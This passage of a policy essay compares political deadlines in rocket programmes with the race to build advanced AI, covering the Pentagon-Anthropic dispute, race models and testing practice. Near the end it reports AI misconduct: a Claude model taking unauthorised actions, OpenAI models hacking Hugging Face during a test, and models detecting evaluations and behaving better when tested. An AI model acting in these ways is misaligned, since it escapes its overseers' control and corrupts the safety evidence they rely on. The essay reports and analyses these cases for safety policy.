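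Hegseth counted testing and certification among the areas where officials had to eliminate "blockers". A "Barrier Removal Board" that met monthly could waive any requirement that was not in a statute. Any office that refused a data request from the department's AI chief had seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary, which put the burden of proof on the office refusing. NASA's readiness reviews also allowed waivers, but the Barrier Removal Board's purpose was to speed projects up.

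There is a reasonable case for the strategy, which mostly concerns using existing models rather than developing more powerful ones. Frequent small trials can expose faults early, and an army that adopts a useful tool too late may lose lives. Hegseth also said he preferred competition between small teams to central planning, which is nearly the opposite of a Manhattan Project. The case is weakest for the agents that help carry out strikes, because their failures may not be small. The Navy approved its own strategy in July 2026, according to the US Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026).

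### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Hegseth gave his officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract. The department was already in dispute over that clause with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and the company agreed to drop all but two, which barred using Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

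The main account of what followed is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake might be. His objection to surveillance was partly technical, but he also thought that the people who wrote existing law had not foreseen what AI could do.

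Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to supply what national defence needs, although this would mean treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

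Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a risk under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about the result.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for criticising the government. She noted that the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model could shut down mid-operation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and it was still open in November, according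 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The department's supporters, including Joel Thayer, writing for a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), argue that an army cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful operations. The government could also point out that a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, though Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix this. At a hearing in May, one of the judges who later ruled for the department called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This opacity is a reason to distrust a supplier's restrictions, but also to avoid letting the model choose whom to kill.

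Hegseth set the deadline and received a specific objection about reliability before it passed. He rejected the objection in an argument about who should decide, not to save time, and Lin's account of the meeting gives no military reason for choosing 27 February. The dispute is therefore better evidence of what happens to an objector than of deadline pressure. Anthropic told the appeals court that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If other suppliers believe that, fewer of them will report that a model is not ready.

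### Ownership, a task force and China's dates

The White House has considered more control over the AI industry but has not yet taken command of it. In June 2026, Trump was open to partial government ownership of AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026). On 29 September, he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", which a White House fact sheet presented as the start of an "era of super intelligence" (The White House, 2026). Days later, he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026), so it cannot by itself order a company to build or stop anything.

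China has published dates for much longer. In July 2017 its State Council issued a plan to catch up with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and for China to enter a new stage of "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

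These dates are political deadlines in that they follow the Chinese planning calendar, in which five-year plans end in 2030 and 2035. Most of the deadlines concern the spread of AI through the economy. Neither document sets a date for AGI or orders a single state project to build it. China might have such a project in secret, but an American government that raced to beat it would be basing its pace on a guess.

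### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how such a race could affect safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They assumed that the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. The model works like this:

1. Each team has a fixed ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete).
2. Safety costs speed. A team's speed is c − s, and the fastest team wins.
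3. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own level of safety. The losers' caution makes no difference.
4. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between them. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has an ability of 1.5, team B has 1.3, both know this, and e is 1. If both choose complete safety, their speeds are 0.5 and 0.3, so A wins and nobody is in danger. But B can cut its safety to 0.75, which raises its speed to 0.55. It would then win, with a 25 per cent chance of disaster. A has to cut its own safety in reply, and this continues until B has no safety left and a speed of 1.3. A can match that speed with a safety level of 0.2, and if ties go to the more able team, A wins. The chance of disaster is then 80 per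 cent, although A was ahead from the start and would have preferred to be careful.

Less enmity gives B a reason to stop earlier. Call A's lead in ability d. If B lets A win, B can expect s × (1 − e), where s is A's safety. To overtake A, B has to cut its own safety to just below s − d, which is then the most it can expect. The two are equal when s = d/e, so A can afford that much safety, up to a maximum of 1. This gives the following chances of disaster:

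| A's lead (d) | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 per cent | 60 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 0.4 | 60 per cent | 20 per cent | 0 |

A larger lead therefore makes the race safer, and more hostility makes it more dangerous. Extra teams usually add to the danger because they narrow the gap between the top two. If each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety.

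Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If two such teams know nothing about their own ability or each other's, the average risk falls from 67 to 50 per cent. A team that knows exactly how far behind it is can work out exactly how much safety it must give up to win. In the model, spying on a rival's progress is therefore harmful, even if it corrects an exaggerated fear.

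The model simplifies the race in several ways. Each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot slow down after seeing a warning sign. More safety always means less speed, though in practice a more reliable system may be quicker to develop, and one team's safety research may help the others. Every team knows the true chance of disaster, unlike NASA's managers and engineers with the shuttle. Each team acts as one person, so nobody inside it can object. The only possible disaster is one that the winning AI causes, which excludes a war between the racers or a government using its AI to seize power. The percentages show the direction of each factor's effect and are not forecasts.

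### Why state control might raise the risk

A government could make the race more hostile, because states may fear for their survival, while companies mostly compete for money. In the model, if A's lead is 0.2 and enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent. An openly declared national project might also persuade China to start its own, which would shrink the American lead.

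The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, compared four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In one of them the American government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. In another, which MIRI favours, countries build the means to halt dangerous AI development together and eventually use them. The third continues today's light regulation, and in the fourth countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage. MIRI's researchers rated the risks as follows:

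| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They concluded that a national project would be unacceptably dangerous. It would have to keep its lead, avoid a war, keep control of its AI and prevent its own leaders from seizing power, and failing at any one could be catastrophic. But they also called light regulation "extremely unsafe", so their report doesn't support leaving AI to companies. The ratings are judgements by people who think building superhuman AI soon would probably cause extinction, and anyone who doubts this will find the first column less persuasive.

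Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, think that talk of extinction is speculative and has helped to weaken safety standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), they argue that people use an arms race with China to justify lower standards for AI than the United States applied to nuclear technology during the Cold War.

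Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. Starr thought experts should estimate a risk and society, through its institutions, should decide whether to accept it. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risk that people already accept. Nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that without one, the companies and organisations that promote AI end up deciding how much danger other people should bear.

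The comparison makes the nuclear age look slightly better than it was, since Starr proposed this limit for civilian power stations and not for the wartime bomb. But Starr gave a number that people could dispute, while Hegseth declared in his memorandum that one risk was greater than another without measuring either. Much of Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism is aimed at private companies, however, and an elected government would answer part of it by setting a limit in public.

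The public knows about Amodei's objection because Anthropic is a private company that could publish its views and sue the government. A secret government project would be unlikely to make such an objection public, and Hegseth's strategy already has a classified annex. An engineer with the same doubts inside a classified programme could lawfully tell only people with the right clearance, most of whom would work for the programme or supervise it. If the government had also absorbed the other leading laboratories, an engineer who resigned would have nowhere else in the country to do the same work.

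Competition does not always protect objectors either. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's concerns because he had other suppliers that did not share them. If there had been only one project, he could not have replaced its team so easily, although he could have replaced its leader.

### Why one project might be safer

The opposing case starts from the race already under way among American companies, none of which can slow down for long without losing its place. A government that controlled all of them could end that race and order a pause without giving a domestic competitor the advantage. It could also protect AI models from theft by foreign spies, which companies may not manage on their own.

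The race model supports part of this argument. In a race between two American companies with abilities of 1.5 and 1.4 and a foreign rival with 1.1, all bitter enemies, the leader is only 0.1 ahead of the next team and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If the two companies merge, the next team is the foreign rival, 0.4 behind, and the risk falls to 60 per cent. It falls further if the merged team is more capable than either company was alone.

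But suppose the two American companies dislike each other much less, with an enmity of 0.25, but remain bitter enemies of the foreign team. The second company is then content to let the leader win at a safety level of 0.4. That is also the most safety the leader can maintain and still beat the foreign rival, so the risk is 60 per cent with or without a merger. A national project therefore helps most if American companies would rather risk a disaster than let one another win. Otherwise it does little about the more dangerous race with China.

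Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), she asks how to make such a project safer if it happens, drawing on interviews with specialists. Her proposals deal directly with the worry that nobody inside could object:

- Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities.
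- Staff could raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve each concern and not merely record it.
- Both leaders and technical staff could start an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, work would stop until the team had made a positive case that the next stage was safe.
- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could forbid the training of a new model.
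- One team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, and a different team would work on reducing it.

A much lower level of danger would trigger a report than a pause, so leaders would have time to think. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

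The checkpoints would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and the board could stop them even if the president's staff were in a hurry. Private companies could adopt many of the same rules, but a company's board answers to its owners, and another company could overtake it during a pause. Congress could in principle bind a single national project much more firmly.

It is less clear that a government would create such a project on these terms. Politicians mostly justify centralising AI as a way to beat China, and in 2024 the commission recommended a programme "dedicated to racing". Congress would have to give a board the power to stop a project it had just funded. The strongest existing model in the government is Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, whose members can waive safeguards but not add them. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks the comparison with the bomb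 is itself misleading policymakers (*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

A national project could also pause only for as long as its lead over the foreign rival allowed. If American models were a year ahead, its leaders could stop for six months to investigate a fault and still be in front. If they were only three months ahead, or believed they were, the same pause would mean falling behind unless China had agreed to stop too. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the project to track its rivals' progress and develop ways to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement, so that it could give up the race if evidence showed that nobody could finish it safely.

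## How far the rocket cases apply to AI

Writers on AI safety often cite Challenger but disagree about its lesson. Some point out that the race to the Moon had been over for years when NASA lost the shuttle's crew in 1986, and conclude that careless organisations can cause a disaster without any race. Others think Challenger shows that haste can cause disasters. According to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 forum essay, schedule pressure drove the decision to launch, and competition between companies now drives the release of AI models in much the same way.

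Challenger is a poor example of a disaster in an unhurried programme, because NASA had promised 24 flights a year, even though it was not racing anyone in 1986. It is also a weaker example of haste than the essay suggests, because the best evidence that the schedule mattered on the evening before the launch is Lawrence Mulloy's remark about waiting until April.

The essay's main AI example is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used the model to debug the software that was testing it. The company disclosed this and called it a potential risk, since a model with bad aims could tamper with its own tests. The essay compares this to the O-ring damage, which NASA also recorded and then accepted. Thiokol's engineers had seen burned rubber, however, whereas the essay reports no sign that Opus 4.6 tampered with anything.

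The same essay describes a broken promise that is closer to what Diane Vaughan meant by normalization of deviance. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its fourth level of safety precautions before training models that needed the third. One of its models reached the third level in May 2025, and by April 2026 the company had still not defined the fourth.

### Apollo as a model for AI companies

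*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* recommends Apollo as the better example. It claims that NASA skipped no step on the way to the Moon and that the Soviets never paused after their failures.

The claim about NASA is too generous. NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon before any crew had flown the lunar module, on a type of rocket that had three serious faults on its previous flight. It had already skipped several test flights by adopting all-up testing. The claim about the Soviets is wrong, since they stopped crewed flights for eighteen months after Komarov's death and tested Soyuz without a crew in the meantime.

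The essay concludes that careful testing got NASA to the Moon, and that a careful AI company could win its race too. Careful testing probably did help. NASA fired every stage of the Saturn V on the ground, while the Soviets lost at least one N1 to faults that a ground test would probably have revealed. But NASA also had more money, an earlier start and no feud over engines. With only two competitors, we can't tell how much each advantage contributed.

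The essay is more convincing when it objects to the idea that the AI industry needs an "AI Chernobyl" before anyone will regulate it properly. Within ten years of the 1986 Challenger disaster, NASA had undone some of the reforms that followed it.

### Disasters leave better records

People chose these cases because something had gone wrong, which makes them poor evidence about deadlines in general. Almost every Soviet and American rocket programme had a political deadline of some kind. Suppose that 90 out of 100 projects have a deadline, and that one project in ten fails whether or not it has one. Nine of the ten failures will then have followed a deadline, even though deadlines do not make failure more likely.

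Measuring the effect of deadlines requires comparing the failure rates of hurried and unhurried projects, just as the Rogers Commission had to count the shuttle flights without damage. Bearden attempted a similar comparison in a study of small spacecraft, but the evidence about the effect of time was weak.

Inquiries add another bias. After a loss, investigators read the memos and find the engineer who gave a warning. People rarely search the files of successful launches for warnings, so it is hard to know how often engineers raised equally serious objections and turned out to be wrong.

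The bias can also make reckless programmes look safer than they were. Soviet censors hid failures for decades, and a reckless project that gets lucky is recorded as a success. By the estimate of Dalal and his colleagues, Challenger could well have survived its launch, and few people would now know about Roger Boisjoly's warnings.

### Polaris, the crash programme that worked

The strongest counterexample is Polaris, the US Navy's first missile for submerged submarines. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, an account by the laboratory that designed the warhead, gives these dates:

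| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| Programme created | December 1956 |
| Original date for the first operational missile | 1963 |
| Original date for full capability | 1965 |
| Date requested for the first warhead after Sputnik | October 1960 |
| First launches from a submerged submarine | 20 July 1960 |
| First patrol, with 16 armed missiles | 15 November 1960 |

The laboratory says the patrol began five years early, but that figure comes from comparing the first submarine with the date for the full system. Compared with the 1963 date, it was still two to three years early. The USS George Washington left port three weeks after the R-16 exploded at Baikonur, so both countries were hurrying to deploy a quick-firing missile in the same autumn.

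Spinardi (1994), in *Success and successors*, writes that for Polaris "schedule was paramount". The Navy's reasons were political. It feared what the Soviet Union might build, and it wanted to establish its right to ballistic missiles before the US Air Force took control of them all.

Polaris failed early and without a crew. According to *Lockheed UGM-27 Polaris*, an article on a website about American missiles, the first test vehicle failed in September 1958, and the Navy had five more failures before its first complete success the following April. Some repairs caused new problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Polaris A1* describes a second stage that overheated because of poor insulation. Engineers covered the area with a continuous layer. The stage had ports that were meant to open and stop its thrust, and the new layer probably kept them shut. On later flights the stage kept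 moving and bumped into the warhead's re-entry vehicle, so the engineers scored the layer around each port.

By April 1960 the Navy's Polaris programme had flown thirty full-size test missiles and made more than 60 dummy firings and "pop-up" tests, which checked that a missile could leave its tube. These figures come from a secret memorandum (U.S. Navy, 1960) that gave admirals answers to Polaris's critics, so it put the programme in a good light. Even so, Polaris was tested far more than the N1, which flew only four times and was too big and expensive to test in this way.

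The design also helped. Polaris burned solid propellant, so nobody had to fuel it before launch. Gas pressure pushed the missile out of the submarine before its motor started, because the designers thought igniting a rocket inside the hull was too dangerous. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, said openly that the first version was "not an ultimate missile". The Navy could meet its date with a modest weapon and improve it afterwards.

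Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, gives a more political explanation, arguing that the programme's leaders were skilled at controlling the bureaucracy around them. They became famous for PERT, a method of planning a project by charting its tasks and how long each should take. Sapolsky thinks they used it as much to keep outsiders from interfering as to manage the work. This helps explain why Polaris was on time, but it is less reassuring about safety, because leaders who can keep outsiders from interfering could also keep out safety inspectors.

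The missile's warhead had a serious hidden fault. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1958, before Livermore could make the warhead inherently safe against an accidental explosion, so the designers added a mechanical safety device. The Navy's 1960 memorandum called the nuclear device proven, but the safety mechanism later corroded, and inspectors found that a large fraction of the warheads would have been duds. The halt in testing was the direct cause, but testing resumed in 1961, and a warhead due in 1963 might have benefited from the new tests.

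Polaris shows that a political deadline can produce a working system years early if the programme can tolerate many test failures. Its warhead shows that a programme can look like a complete success while an important part does not work.

### A private company in a hurry

Companies hurry too. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor activated software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus and had tried hard to cut costs, keep to its schedule and avoid slowing the production line.

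Boeing had received warnings too. In 2015 one of its engineers asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a factory manager, urged the head of the 737 programme to stop the production line because tired workers were making mistakes. Pierson told Congress that he had said the military would stop in such conditions, and that his superior had replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

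If Pierson remembered the conversation correctly, it links an objection to a commercial motive more directly than most of the rocket evidence links an objection to a deadline. But Pierson warned about workmanship, while the committee mostly faulted the aircraft's software and how Boeing had certified it. The engineer's question in 2015 was much closer to the cause.

An independent regulator can stop a company, but a government agency is not necessarily independent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the repair. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and the FAA did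 so two days later.

### How AI companies test and pause

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months to study its earlier model GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. A year later, according to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, outside evaluators still typically had days to test a model, and companies were releasing new models weeks apart. Automated tests may find in hours problems that once took a week to find, but they can only check for problems that somebody has thought of.

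Companies have also chosen to wait. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because the company was unsure how safe it was. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the two incidents that led to the pause, a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already announced its own pause.

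METR, an independent organisation, evaluates AI models and reviews companies' claims about the risks they pose. No outside body reviewed the N1 or the R-16 in this way. But METR can only publish its opinion. Also, if a model is safe mainly because it is too weak to do serious harm, the next model may not be safe.

By September 2026 Amodei had come to believe that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, as he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but still rejected a general pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The expectation that a rival will succeed is one of the oldest reasons for setting a political deadline, and here it influences a private company.

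Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

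Forecasters thought it would make little difference to the pace of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Anthropic's research would continue during those six weeks with the models it already had. Lifland expected more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, made their own estimates for superintelligence:

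| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent because both rely on the same model of AI progress. They also measure only how much later a capability would arrive. NASA's stand-down after the Apollo fire was useful because engineers rebuilt the spacecraft, and Anthropic's delay could be useful in the same way if the company fixes its security and alignment by January. Six weeks is very little time for that compared with NASA's twenty months.

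In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support international tools for slowing down AI development. It said that each company, and each country, was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Putting the companies under state control would therefore deal with only part of the problem.

### Where rockets and AI differ

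Before a rocket launch, managers can call a meeting and ask for objections, and everyone knows that it will soon be too late to stop. AI models have no single moment like this. A company trains a model for weeks or months, and its own staff may use it for research before the public has heard of it. Objections are easier to postpone because there always seems to be a later stage at which to raise them. But some mistakes are also easier to reverse, since a company can stop a training run or withdraw a model, while nobody could call Challenger back after launch. A waiting period would give AI something closer to a launch date. Hegseth's rule that the newest models should be in use within 30 days instead hurries deployment and creates a new deadline with every release.

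Rocket failures are also easier to see than AI failures. According to *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 3*, a history of an American missile test unit, engineers could usually find the exact cause of a failed flight from the recorded data and correct it before the next launch. An AI system may go wrong without anyone noticing. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes how OpenAI's models had access for months during training to what was in effect a shared message board. The company found out only after its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. This makes haste more dangerous for AI, because the Polaris method of failing often and learning from it depends on noticing the failures. The difference is one of degree, though, since the O-ring damage was invisible until the boosters came back and the Polaris warheads decayed unseen inside their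 missiles.

The damage from a rocket failure is mostly local. Range staff moved everyone to safety before the second N1 flew, so the explosion wrecked a launch pad and hurt nobody. An AI developer cannot move people out of reach of a model that millions use, or of one that copies itself to computers the developer does not control. Most AI failures so far have done far less damage than an exploding rocket, and a company can often correct a fault for all its users at once. But the worst case for AI is much worse than for a rocket, and the people at risk have not accepted the danger as an astronaut does.

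Engineers can hold a rocket stage down and run its engines, and they understand the physics well enough to know roughly what the result means. Nobody has a comparable theory of what goes on inside a large AI model. But AI is much easier to test repeatedly. Kuznetsov's engines could be fired only once, so the N1 flew on engines that nobody had ever run. A company can test the same model it will release thousands of times at little cost, and so collect more evidence than any rocket programme could. If a model fails at random in one task out of 1,000, the chance that it will pass 3,000 tests in a row is only about 5 per cent (0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

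The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. It may not, because a model, unlike an O-ring, can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked AI models to distinguish records of tests from records of real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

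A model that recognises a test may or may not behave better during it. But suppose a model does something harmful in one real task out of 100, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Its testers would see harm in only one test out of 1,000 and underestimate the danger tenfold. More tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong figure. They would need tests that the model could not distinguish from real work, or a way to examine its internal workings, and a company with only a few days before a release has little time to develop either.
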